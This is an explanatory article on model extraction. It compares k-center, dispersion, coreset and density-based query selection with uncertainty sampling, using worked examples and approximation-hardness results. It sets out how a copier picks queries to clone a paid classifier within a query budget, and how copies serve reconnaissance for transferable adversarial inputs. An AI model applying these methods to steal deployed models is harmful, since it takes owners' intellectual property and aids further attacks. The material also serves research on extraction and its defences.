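# Choosing spread-out queries for model extraction: k-center, p-dispersion and coreset selection compared with uncertainty sampling

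## What is model extraction, and why does the choice of queries matter?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs. The copier sends inputs to the *victim model*, records the outputs, and trains a *surrogate model* on the pairs, without seeing the victim's parameters or training data. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) calls the victim the secret model, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it the target model. Both call the copy a substitute.

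Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) describe a company that trains an image classifier, puts it on a cloud server and charges customers to label their pictures. A customer who keeps the pictures and labels can train another classifier on them, and it may be good enough that the customer stops paying or opens a rival service. Copying a simple classifier can take very few queries. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who copied a model of handwritten digits with 100 queries costing less than a dollar.

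Copying a larger model takes more answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) listed then-current prices of $0.0001 per online prediction from Amazon and $0.0005 from Microsoft. At those rates 30,000 answers cost $3 or $15, which would hardly deter anyone. At a cent per answer they would cost $300. Many services also cap how fast a customer may send queries. The *query budget* is the number of inputs that the copier may have the victim label.

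Unlabelled inputs, by contrast, are easy to get. Pal and colleagues used 120,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, with a budget of 10,000 to 30,000 queries. The photographs form the *pool*, and the copier must choose which 8% to 25% of them to send. A good choice gives high *label efficiency*, meaning a better surrogate for the same budget.

### Accuracy and fidelity

"Better" has two meanings here, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label. *Fidelity* is the share on which surrogate and victim agree. If f is the victim and g the surrogate,

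fidelity = (number of test inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs).

The true labels do not enter into it. Some papers, *ActiveThief* among them, call this quantity agreement.

Fidelity and accuracy differ when the victim makes mistakes. Suppose the victim labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A surrogate that repeats all the victim's answers has 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy. If it instead labeled all 100 images correctly, its fidelity would fall to 90%.

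Whether someone copying a model wants accuracy or fidelity depends on their purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job and has no use for the victim's mistakes, so the aim is accuracy. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a stand-in for preparing a further attack, such as a search for slightly altered images that the victim will misclassify. Images found using the copy work on the victim more often when both models make the same mistakes, so the aim is fidelity.

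Fidelity also has a limit that no choice of queries can remove. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same labelled data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, changing only the random seeds. The models agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images. When the seeds were also fixed, leaving only the randomness from the graphics hardware, agreement was 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, with different seeds, it was 60.2%. A selection method that reaches 93% on a task like this may therefore have no room to improve, and a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the test used.

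The distinction also applies to language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the surrogate's capability on held-out tasks separately from its fidelity. Extraction methods rank differently on the two measures, and a larger query budget can improve one measure while hurting the other.

### Hard and soft labels

Answers differ in how much information they contain. A *hard label* gives only the top class, such as "cat". A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, such as cat 0.55, dog 0.40, fox 0.05. Jagielski and colleagues list two kinds of answer between these: the top label with its score, and the scores of the top few classes. They also list one that is more detailed than a soft label, the raw numbers from which the network computes its probabilities.

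A soft label gives a probability for each class, so it can show that a photo of a cat also looks rather like a dog, whereas a hard label gives only the most likely class. Pal and colleagues got higher fidelity from soft labels on every dataset where they compared the two, but they ran their main experiments on hard labels because many commercial services return only those.

The copier can measure uncertainty even when the victim returns only hard labels. The scores described below use the surrogate's probabilities, which are always available in full because the copier runs the surrogate on its own machine.

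### The selection loop

Most of the methods compared here choose their queries in rounds. In *ActiveThief* the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random *seed set* from the pool and have the victim label it.
2. Train the surrogate on all the labels bought so far.
3. Run the surrogate over the rest of the pool. This uses up none of the budget.
4. Apply a selection rule to the surrogate's outputs, pick the next batch, and send it to the victim.
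5. Retrain the surrogate from scratch on the enlarged set, and return to step 3 until the budget is gone.

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, sets aside 20% of the query budget for a validation set, used to decide when to stop training, and 10% for the seed set. It divides the rest equally among the rounds. With 10,000 queries and ten rounds, there are 2,000 random inputs for validation, 1,000 for the seed set, and 700 queries in each round. Even an "active" copier therefore chooses three in ten queries at random, which limits the difference that any selection rule can make.

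The size of the batch is a compromise. Choosing one input at a time lets the copier use every previous answer to pick the next input, but requires retraining the surrogate after each answer. The copier can instead send all the queries at once, but only if the selection rule does not depend on the surrogate. A rule based only on distances between inputs meets this condition, provided that the distances are not computed from the surrogate's outputs.

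### Active learning, with a model as the labeller

The loop comes from *active learning*, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The usual motive, according to Settles (2009) in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, is that unlabelled data are plentiful but labelling them takes an expert's time. Transcribing speech word by word, for example, can take ten times as long as the recording.

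Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that model extraction is very nearly the same problem as active learning. An active learner sends inputs to an *oracle*, receives labels, and tries to approximate the oracle's labelling rule in as few queries as possible. Someone copying a model does the same, with a paid prediction service as the oracle. So if an active-learning algorithm can generate its own inputs and reaches a given error in q queries, a copier who runs it against the service reaches the same error in q queries.

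A simple example shows how much the choice of queries can matter. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, and the model being copied outputs −1 to the left of some hidden point and +1 to the right. A copier who sends random inputs needs on the order of 1/ε labels to locate the point with error ε, while one who always queries the middle of the remaining interval needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 labels compared with 7.

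Deep networks have no such line to bisect. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for random deep networks, most learning-based methods need a number of samples exponential in the depth. Real networks are not random, but the logarithmic saving still does not carry over to them, so experiments are needed to tell whether a selection rule helps.

A major difference between model extraction and ordinary active learning is that the labeller is itself a model, so it will label any input. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters, and the human annotators found many of them to be unrecognisable hybrids. A classifier would have labelled every image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore argue that extraction is closest to *query synthesis*, where the learner invents its inputs, rather than to selection from a pool.

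For image classifiers, drawing queries from a pool of natural images has still worked better than generating them, because some labels reveal little about the victim model. When Pal and colleagues sent uniform noise to victim models, a single class dominated the predictions, such as 6 for a digit classifier and "frog" for a classifier of everyday objects. A copier learns little about the other classes from such labels. Natural images, even of unrelated subjects, produce more varied labels.

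What counts as a wrong label also changes when the labels come from a model instead of people. Human annotators make mistakes, so an active learner has to tolerate noise. For a copier who wants fidelity, the victim's answer is correct by definition, so there is no noise unless the owner deliberately perturbs the answers. For a copier who wants accuracy, each of the victim's mistakes is a wrong label that uses as much of the query budget as a correct one.

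### Uncertainty sampling

Spread-based methods have to compete with *uncertainty sampling*, which queries the inputs for which the current surrogate's predictions are least certain. Lewis and Gale (1994) named the method in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise rare topics among about 319,000 newswire headlines. In each round, they obtained labels for the four headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the topic was closest to 0.5. In the best case, this cut the number of labels needed for a given quality 500-fold.

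With more than two classes, "least sure" can mean several things. Write p₁, p₂, … for the probabilities that the surrogate assigns to the classes. The score that Pal and colleagues use is the *entropy*,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. The copier queries the inputs with the highest H. The lecture slides in the University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014) set two other scores beside it. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and a small gap means high uncertainty. *Least confidence* is one minus the highest probability.

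These scores can disagree. Take two inputs and three classes, with natural logarithms:

| Input | Surrogate's probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Entropy selects B, where the surrogate has not ruled out any class. The margin selects A, where two classes are almost tied and one label might settle which side of the boundary the input is on. Least confidence gives A and B the same score. When a paper reports that a method beat "uncertainty", it is worth checking which score the paper used.

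Another group of scores measures the *distance to the decision boundary*, the surface where the surrogate's answer changes from one class to another. For a linear classifier, this distance has a simple formula. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, outputs a number whose sign gives the class, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues generate random points and query the one whose number is nearest zero. A deep network has no such formula, so Pal and colleagues estimate the distance with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that flips the surrogate's answer. They then send the victim the original versions of the images that need the least change.

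### The random baseline, and the trouble with batches

A selection rule has to beat random choice to be worth using, because random queries need no surrogate, scores or repeated training. Settles considers one method better than another if its learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels, is higher at most or all points. In his example of classifying messages as being about baseball or hockey, uncertainty sampling reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labels, while random choice reached 0.730. Extraction papers also use random choice as a baseline. For example, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compares random hard-label queries with *ActiveThief*.

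Choosing queries at random works worst when some classes are rare. Lewis and Gale point out that if one text in a thousand belongs to the topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Random choice is a stronger baseline when the pool's classes are more evenly mixed, because it reproduces the pool's proportions and favours no region over another.

The main objection to uncertainty sampling is that it can choose many near-duplicate queries, because it favours some regions of the input space and scores each input separately. Two nearly identical photographs get nearly identical scores, so if one ranks among the most uncertain in the pool, the other does too, along with any other shots of the same scene. If the copier bought one label at a time and retrained the surrogate after each, the first answer would probably make the surrogate more certain about the rest, and they would drop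 down the ranking. In a batch of 700, the copier can't retrain the surrogate until the victim has labelled every query, and so may pay for the same information many times.

Lewis and Gale already guarded against the simplest form of this, exact duplicates. They took half of each batch from just above a probability of 0.5 and half from just below. Exact duplicates share a score, so they could normally fill no more than half the batch. This does not guard against near-duplicates. Pal and colleagues similarly note that images chosen for being close to the decision boundary are each informative, but nothing prevents redundancy among them.

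A second difficulty is that the uncertainty scores are only as good as the surrogate that produces them. In the early rounds, the surrogate has been trained on few labels, so its uncertainty may reflect the chance makeup of the seed set more than the victim's behavior. Lewis and Gale thought that getting usable measures of certainty from very few examples was perhaps the hardest requirement of their method.

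Spread-based selection addresses the first difficulty by choosing inputs that are far from one another and from those already labelled, so a near-duplicate of a chosen input ranks last instead of next. It can also avoid the second if the distances don't come from the half-trained surrogate. However, it doesn't check whether an input is worth querying. As Pal and colleagues note, a diverse batch may include many inputs that the surrogate learns nothing from, such as an unusual photograph that it already classifies as the victim does.

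## What do k-center, p-dispersion and coreset selection each optimise?

Choosing inputs that lie far apart requires a way to measure the distance between them. The usual approach is to run each input through an *encoder*, a neural network that turns it into a vector of numbers called an *embedding*, and measure distances between the vectors. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the activations of an image classifier's final fully connected layer as the embedding and measured straight-line distance. Once the distance is chosen, "spread out" can still mean several things, and the different definitions lead to quite different queries.

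### Three objectives

Let P be the pool, S the set of selected inputs, and d(x, y) the distance between two inputs. The *covering radius* of S is the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest selected point:

r(S) = max over x in P of [ min over s in S of d(x, s) ].

*K-center* selection chooses k points to make the radius r(S) as small as possible. The problem comes from facility location, the study of where to put facilities such as warehouses and fire stations. If the pool points are houses and the selected points are fire stations, k-center minimises the longest drive from any house to its nearest station. In active learning some inputs already have labels, and Sener and Savarese treat these as already selected, so a new query right next to a labelled input barely reduces the radius.

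*Max-min dispersion* means choosing p points so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. It maximises the smallest gap,

g(S) = min over pairs s, t in S of d(s, t).

*Sum-dispersion* means choosing p points so that all the pairwise distances add up to as much as possible. It maximises

D(S) = sum over pairs s, t in S of d(s, t).

Dividing D(S) by the number of pairs gives the average distance, so when p is fixed, the set with the largest sum also has the largest average.

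The dispersion problems have a different origin from k-center. *Programming Models for Facility Dispersion* (Kuby, 1987) deals with facilities that endanger one another and franchises that should not compete for the same trade. A software tutorial by Olson, Gaboardi and colleagues notes that p-dispersion, unlike the other location models in their library, does not consider where the clients are. Likewise, the formula for r(S) includes the pool P, while those for g(S) and D(S) contain only the selected points. In model extraction, the unselected points matter a great deal because the surrogate has to imitate the victim there without having seen its answers. K-center measures how far those points are from the selected ones, whereas the dispersion objectives produce coverage only as a side effect, if at all.

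Max-min dispersion gives a bound for k-center. As Kuby noted, half the largest achievable minimum gap between p points is a lower bound on the best covering radius for p − 1 centres. If p points all lie at least g apart and p − 1 centres cover them, two of the points must share a nearest centre, and at least one of those two is g/2 or more away from it. A large sum of distances gives no such bound, because two tight clumps far apart have a large sum, yet two centres can cover them both within a small radius.

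Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for all three objectives, so large pools need a heuristic. The usual one, *farthest-first traversal*, starts from any point or from the seed set and repeatedly adds the pool point farthest from its nearest selected point. It suits both k-center and max-min dispersion because each new point is the worst-covered point in the pool, so its distance to the nearest earlier pick equals the current covering radius. That radius never grows as points are added, so if the traversal began from a single point, the smallest gap between selected points is at least the final covering radius.

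### Two misleading names

The term *p-dispersion* can mean maximising either the smallest distance between selected points (the max-min problem) or the sum of the distances between them (the sum problem). Kuby used it for the max-min problem and called the sum version "maxisum dispersion". Erkut's *The discrete p-dispersion problem* (1990) also uses the max-min definition. But *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for the Maximum Diversity Problem* (2010) lists "p-dispersion" among the names for the sum problem, citing Erkut, and some work on model extraction also uses the sum version. When a paper reports results for "p-dispersion", the reader has to check the formula to know which problem it means.

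The sum version has unusually many names. Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen (2016) give three in *Local Search for Max-Sum Diversification*. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) uses "max-sum p-dispersion", which is hard to misread. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that "remote clique" means the sum of the distances in one paper and their mean in another. Chakraborty, Kundu and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Maximizing Diversity in (near-)Median String Selection* by writing "sum dispersion" and "min dispersion".

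| Objective | Quantity | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| K-center | smallest r(S) | minimax facility location; often "coreset" in deep active learning |
| Max-min dispersion | largest g(S) | p-dispersion in the classical sense; min dispersion; MaxMin |
| Sum-dispersion | largest D(S) | maxisum dispersion; max-sum diversification; maximum diversity problem; remote clique; sometimes p-dispersion |

*Coreset* is the other name that needs care. In the general sense, which Cevallos and colleagues describe, a coreset is a small subset of the data on which solving a problem gives nearly the same result as solving it on everything. Sener and Savarese applied this to training. They wanted a subset S such that a model trained on S does about as well on the whole pool as on S itself. The quantity to minimise is then

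| (average loss over P) − (average loss over S) |,

where the loss measures how wrong the trained model is on each input.

Nobody can compute this before buying the labels, because the loss on an input depends on its label. Sener and Savarese instead proved an upper bound that shrinks with the covering radius, and chose points to minimise that radius. That is why "coreset" in deep active learning usually means k-center, most often the greedy farthest-first version. The name describes what Sener and Savarese hoped to get from the subset, but the selection rule uses only distances. They cite earlier coresets for support vector machines and k-means clustering, which come from different algorithms.

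### Eleven points on a line

A small example shows how much the objectives differ. Suppose the pool is the points 0, 1, 2, …, 10 on a line and the budget is four queries.

K-center can pick {1, 4, 7, 9}. Every other point is then next to a selected one, so the covering radius is 1. No choice does better, since a radius of 0 would require selecting all eleven points.

Max-min dispersion can pick {0, 3, 7, 10}, which has a smallest gap of 3. A smallest gap of 4 is impossible because the three gaps would need a line of length at least 12. The covering radius of {0, 3, 7, 10} is 2, because the point 5 is two steps from both 3 and 7. Other sets tie for the best gap, including {0, 3, 6, 9}, which has a covering radius of 1, but the max-min objective ranks them all equally.

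Sum-dispersion picks {0, 1, 9, 10}. The six pairwise distances are 1, 9, 10, 8, 9 and 1, which total 38. The covering radius is 4, since the point 5 is four steps from the nearest selected point. The max-min set, {0, 3, 7, 10}, has a distance sum of 34, about a tenth lower, but half the covering radius.

A little algebra explains the choice. For four selected points a < b < c < d, the six distances add up to

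D = 3d + c − b − 3a.

The sum grows whenever a or b moves left and whenever c or d moves right. The best four points on a line are therefore always the two leftmost and the two rightmost in the pool. With a budget of 100, they would be the fifty leftmost and the fifty rightmost. In this example, the best set includes the closest neighbours in the pool, 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, which are the kind of near-duplicates that spread-based selection is supposed to remove.

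Farthest-first traversal from 0 first adds 10, the farthest point, and then 5. The points 2, 3, 7 and 8 are then each two steps from their nearest selected point, and choosing the lowest gives {0, 10, 5, 2}. The covering radius is 2, twice the optimum.

Max-min dispersion can also leave a point far from every selected point. Take the pool {0, 1, 50, 100, 101}, again with a budget of four. Any four of these points include both 0 and 1 or both 100 and 101, so the smallest gap is always 1 and all five possible sets tie. One of them is {0, 1, 100, 101}, which leaves 50 at a distance of 49 from the nearest selected point. Farthest-first traversal starting at 0 avoids this because it picks 101 and then 50. This greedy rule can therefore give better coverage than an exact max-min solution.

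### Rules that follow the density of the pool

Two other families of rules also select "representative" points, but with a different aim. *K-means* places k centres so that the squared distances from all pool points to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible:

minimise the sum over x in P of [ min over j of d(x, cⱼ)² ].

The k-means centres are averages and may not be in the pool, so the copier queries the pool point nearest each centre. *K-medoids* restricts the centres to pool points and usually sums distances rather than squared distances. Both methods minimise a sum over the pool, whereas k-center minimises the maximum distance. A thousand photographs of the same kind add a thousand terms to the sum, but only the one farthest from its nearest centre can affect the maximum.

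On the eleven points, k-means forms three groups of three and one group of two, for instance with centres at 1, 4, 7 and 9.5. The pool points nearest these centres can be {1, 4, 7, 9}, the same set as k-center. The two rules agree here because the pool is evenly spaced.

*Herding* aims to select a sample that resembles the pool as a whole. At each step it adds the pool point that brings the average embedding of the selected set closest to that of the pool. A batch active-learning method by Zheng Wang and Jieping Ye, which Sener and Savarese used as a baseline, similarly keeps the distribution of the selected points close to that of the pool, but also uses uncertainty.

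On the line, with each point's position as its embedding, the pool average is 5. Herding picks 5, then 4 (tied with 6), then 6, then 3 (tied with 7). The set {5, 4, 6, 3} has an average of 4.5, close to the pool's, but its covering radius is 4, as bad as sum-dispersion's. One dimension puts herding at a disadvantage because there is only one average to match. An embedding with hundreds of coordinates has hundreds of averages, and matching them all forces more variety. Still, herding does not optimise coverage, and picking points in the middle of a dense region is often the easiest way to match an average.

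### One point far away

Now add a point at 100, which might represent a corrupted photograph or the pool's only example of a rare class. The budget is still four. Where several sets tie, the table shows one of them.

| Rule | Selected from 0–10 | Covering radius | Selected after adding 100 | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-center | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 1 | 2, 5, 8, 100 | 2 |
| Max-min dispersion | 0, 3, 7, 10 | 2 | 0, 5, 10, 100 | 2 |
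| Sum-dispersion | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 4 | 0, 1, 10, 100 | 4 |
| Farthest-first from 0 | 0, 10, 5, 2 | 2 | 0, 100, 10, 5 | 2 |
| K-means | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 1 | 1, 5, 9, 100 | 2 |
| Herding | 5, 4, 6, 3 | 4 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 90 |

Every rule except herding queries the distant point, which random choice would include one time in three. k-center has to query it, because leaving 100 out would make the covering radius at least 90. That leaves three queries to cover the original eleven points, so the best radius there rises from 1 to 2. This increase follows from the dispersion lower bound. Four of the original points can be chosen 3 apart, so three centres cannot achieve a radius below 1.5, and because the distances are whole numbers, the radius must be at least 2.

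For sum-dispersion, distances to the new point dominate the sum. The set {0, 1, 10, 100} has a distance sum of 309 and {0, 5, 10, 100} has 305, a difference of just over 1%, even though the first set's covering radius is twice as large. Herding doesn't select the new point, but that point raises the pool average to about 12.9, so all four queries are close to the right-hand end of the original points.

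K-means selects the distant point here, as k-center does, only because the pool is so small. Suppose the pool holds many copies of each of the points 0 to 10, but still only one point at 100. K-medoids stops selecting the distant point once there are more than 30 copies of each, and k-means, which gives large distances more weight by squaring them, stops at about 1,500. Above those numbers, the total distance (squared, for k-means) is smaller with all four centres among the points 0 to 10 than with three there and one at 100. K-center selects the distant point however many copies there are.

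Sener and Savarese regarded this as a weakness of k-center and also built a version that tolerates outliers. It may leave a fixed number of points uncovered, which they set at one in 10,000 of the unlabelled inputs. In the small example, allowing it to skip one point restores the original answer, {1, 4, 7, 9} with a radius of 1. Their k-median baseline, which queried cluster centres, had the opposite fault. They thought these centres probably lay in areas that the random seed set already covered, so that the baseline missed the tails of the data.

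### Why a large distance sum does not imply coverage

The result for sum-dispersion also holds in higher dimensions. If all the selected points but one are fixed, the sum of the distances from the remaining point to the others is a convex function of its position, because each distance is convex. A convex function on a region takes its largest value on the boundary, so moving the point outward from the interior in some direction always increases the sum. *FPT Algorithms for Diverse Collections of Hitting Sets* (2019) notes that, for points in a square, any locally optimal arrangement puts every point on the boundary, and the best arrangement puts them all at the corners.

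*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a numerical example of this case, using 16 points in a unit square. Placing four points on each corner gives an average pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an arrangement that spreads the points over the square gives only 0.71. The corner arrangement has just four distinct locations, so a copier who queried those points would pay for each answer four times. Near-duplicates in a real pool have almost the same effect.

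Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that maximising the smallest gap, by contrast, does produce an even arrangement, because it keeps moving the closest points apart. But the smallest gap is a poor way to compare two given sets. A well-spread set with one duplicate has a smallest gap of 0, so it ranks below a cramped set with no duplicates. The smallest gap is therefore also unreliable for judging a finished batch of queries, even if it was sensible to maximise it when choosing them.

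These examples allow points anywhere in the square, but the pattern persists when points must come from a finite pool, as a copier's must. Parreño, Álvarez-Valdés and Martí, in *Measuring Diversity*, found that optimal sum-dispersion solutions selected points near the border and none in the central region, with some points very close together. Drosou and Pitoura (2012), in *DisC Diversity*, used several rules to select 15 points from a clustered two-dimensional dataset. Sum-dispersion selected mostly from the outskirts, and k-medoids selected only central points. Max-min dispersion covered the areas better than either, but it selected nothing from the dense middles of the clusters. Drosou and Pitoura used greedy methods for both dispersion problems, so their results show typical behaviour more than exact optima.

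Cunden, Cuppone and colleagues (2026), in *The Most Dispersed Subset of Random Points in R^d*, studied which subset of a random pool has the largest sum of *squared* distances. They proved that on a line, some optimal set always consists of a block of the leftmost points and a block of the rightmost points. In more dimensions, they conjectured but did not prove that, for a large pool whose distribution looks the same in every direction, the optimal set is all the points outside a ball around the pool's centre. They based the conjecture on the one-dimensional case, then derived it again with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that involves steps without rigorous justification. Simulations with a greedy algorithm on 500 points in the plane agreed with it.

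For a standard two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the radius of the empty ball has a simple formula. If the budget allows a share α of the pool, then

R = √(2 ln(1/α)).

With 10,000 queries from a pool of 120,000, as in the smallest *ActiveThief* budget, α is 1/12 and R is about 2.23. Every queried point is then more than 2.23 standard deviations from the centre, and the other eleven-twelfths of the pool, including its densest part, is never queried.

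Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian cloud, almost all points lie about 22.6 from the centre, and the ball for the same budget would have a radius of about 23.6, only 4% more. The edge then contains points in every direction, so preferring it does less harm than in the plane. It is unclear how much this helps a copier, because real embeddings have clusters and stretched directions. A distance sum favours points at the far ends of these.

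For M selected points, the sum of squared distances over all pairs equals M times the sum of the points' squared distances from their average. The sum over pairs depends only on how far each point is from the average, so whether two selected points are neighbours makes no difference.

This matters for *cosine distance*, the usual choice for text, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Cosine distance equals half the squared distance after scaling every embedding to length 1. All points then lie on a sphere, and the sum of the squared distances becomes M² minus the squared length of the vector sum of the M scaled embeddings. This is largest when the scaled embeddings add up to zero, which happens when they are spread evenly over the sphere but also when they form two tight clumps on opposite sides.

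That may partly explain why average distance did poorly in Su and colleagues' benchmark for measures of diversity. They made series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, from either simulated vectors or Wikipedia texts. In each series, one of three properties rose in five steps while the others stayed fixed: the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how different the categories were. Average pairwise distance is the most common measure in language research, yet several alternatives beat it on all three properties. Graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a graph, did best overall. The benchmark is only indirect evidence about extraction, because it tested how well a score ranks finished datasets, not how well a surrogate learns from points chosen to maximise that score.

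A copier can check coverage before querying the victim, because the covering radius depends only on the distance from each pool point to its nearest selected point. One stray input can determine the maximum, as the point at 100 did, so it also helps to look at the whole distribution of those distances. If a batch has a large distance sum but the typical pool point is still far from its nearest query, the selected points are concentrated at the edges.

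## How hard is it to find the most spread-out set?

The number of ways to choose 1,000 queries from a pool of 50,000 inputs has more than 2,100 digits, so a copier cannot check every set. Cleverer exact methods also work only on small pools. For sum-dispersion, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* that such methods handle 80 points in 60 seconds but struggle with 100.

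K-center, max-min dispersion and sum-dispersion are all *NP-hard*. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

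NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some pools are easy. *A Couple of Simple Algorithms for k-Dispersion* (2025) describes a fast algorithm for max-min dispersion. When the pool consists of many uniformly random points in a square, the algorithm gets within 1% of the best possible gap with high probability. For pools in general, it is useful to know how close to the optimum a fast algorithm is guaranteed to get.

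An algorithm has an *approximation factor* of 2 if its covering radius is always at most twice the smallest possible or, for the dispersion problems, if its gap or sum is always at least half the largest possible. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) is much stronger because, for any error above zero, such as 10% or 0.1%, it provides a polynomial-time algorithm that stays within that error, although the running time may rise steeply as the error shrinks. An NP-hard problem can have a PTAS because NP-hardness only rules out polynomial-time algorithms that are always exact.

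### Why farthest-first traversal is within a factor of 2

Farthest-first traversal finds a solution within a factor of 2 of optimal for both k-center and max-min dispersion. The proofs rely only on the *triangle inequality*, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A distance with this property is a *metric*.

For k-center, the traversal's covering radius is at most twice the best possible. Let r be the covering radius after the traversal has selected k points, so some pool point z lies at distance r from its nearest selected point. The selected points are also at least r apart, as the previous section explained, so adding z gives k + 1 points with no two closer than r. By Kuby's lower bound, which rests on the triangle inequality, no k centres can cover these points within a radius smaller than r/2.

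For max-min dispersion, let g* be the largest possible smallest gap between p points in the pool, and let O be a set of p points that achieves it. No selected point can be closer than g*/2 to two members of O, because those two would then be less than g* apart. So while the traversal has selected fewer than p points, at least one member of O is at least g*/2 from every selected point. The traversal adds the point in the pool farthest from those already selected, which is at least as far away as that member. Each added point is therefore at least g*/2 from all earlier ones, so the final smallest gap is at least g*/2.

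Neither proof depends on the starting point. Both also work when the traversal starts from inputs that already have labels, provided that the optimum includes the same labelled inputs. The copier can also use the k-center proof to check the result, because no selection could have achieved a radius smaller than half the final one. On the eleven-point line of the previous section, the traversal from 0 ended with a radius of 2 where 1 was possible, so it can do as badly as the bound allows.

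Cosine distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the factor of 2 does not apply to it directly. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the embeddings scaled to unit length, so both distances rank all pairs in the same order, and the traversal selects the same points with either. These points are within a factor of 2 of the optimum in Euclidean distance, and therefore within a factor of 4 in cosine distance.

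According to *On Small Pair Decompositions for Point Sets* (2026), Gonzalez published the k-center guarantee in 1985, with an algorithm whose running time is proportional to k times the size of the pool. Hochbaum and Shmoys reached the same factor that year by a different method. For max-min dispersion, according to *Approximation Algorithms For The Euclidean Dispersion Problems* (2021), White achieved a factor of 3, and Ravi, Rosenkrantz and Tayi later proved a factor of 2, published in 1994.

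### Why no fast algorithm can promise more

For general metrics, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for either problem unless P = NP. The proof uses a *graph*, meaning a set of dots with lines between some of them. Let the dots be the pool, with two dots at distance 1 if a line joins them and at distance 2 if not. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because no two dots are more than 2 apart, and any detour through a third dot has length at least 1 + 1 = 2.

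A selection of k dots has a covering radius of 1 if every other dot is joined by a line to one of them, and otherwise 2. An algorithm with a factor below 2 would therefore have to find a selection with radius 1 whenever one exists. This is the *dominating set* problem, which is NP-hard. Likewise, p dots have a smallest gap of 2 only if no line joins any two of them. Deciding whether such dots exist is the *independent set* problem, which is also NP-hard.

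k-center remains hard to approximate even with a small budget. *Tight Lower Bounds for Approximate & Exact k-Center in R^d* (2022) cites evidence that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2, even if its running time grows arbitrarily fast with k, as long as it is polynomial in the pool size. If distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality, using distances of 1 and 1,000,000 in the same graph rules out a factor below a million. Ravi and colleagues proved that, in this setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for max-min dispersion unless P = NP.

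### What changes with Euclidean distance

Most graphs of this kind do not fit into Euclidean space. Suppose one dot is at distance 1 from three others, and those three are at distance 2 from each other. Each pair of the three would have to lie on opposite sides of the first dot, which is impossible for three dots. Better approximation factors might therefore be possible for embeddings.

Algorithms for k-center have little room for improvement. Feder and Greene showed in 1988 that even in the plane, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.82 unless P = NP. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Continuous Euclidean k-Center* (2026) still gives 1.82 and 2 as the lower and upper bounds. These bounds are for centres that may lie anywhere in the space, whereas a copier can query only pool points. The proof for farthest-first traversal holds for both versions because it doesn't depend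 on where the best centres lie.

The lower limit of 1.82 does not automatically apply when centres must come from the pool, but finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) includes a lemma showing that a graph on n dots fits into Euclidean space if its two distances differ by no more than about 1/n. Informally, n points can all be equally far from one another in n − 1 dimensions, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and each distance can then be changed slightly. With distances of 1 and 1 + 1/n, an exact k-center algorithm would again solve the dominating set problem. However, the difference between the distances is too small for this argument to rule out algorithms that only get close to the optimum.

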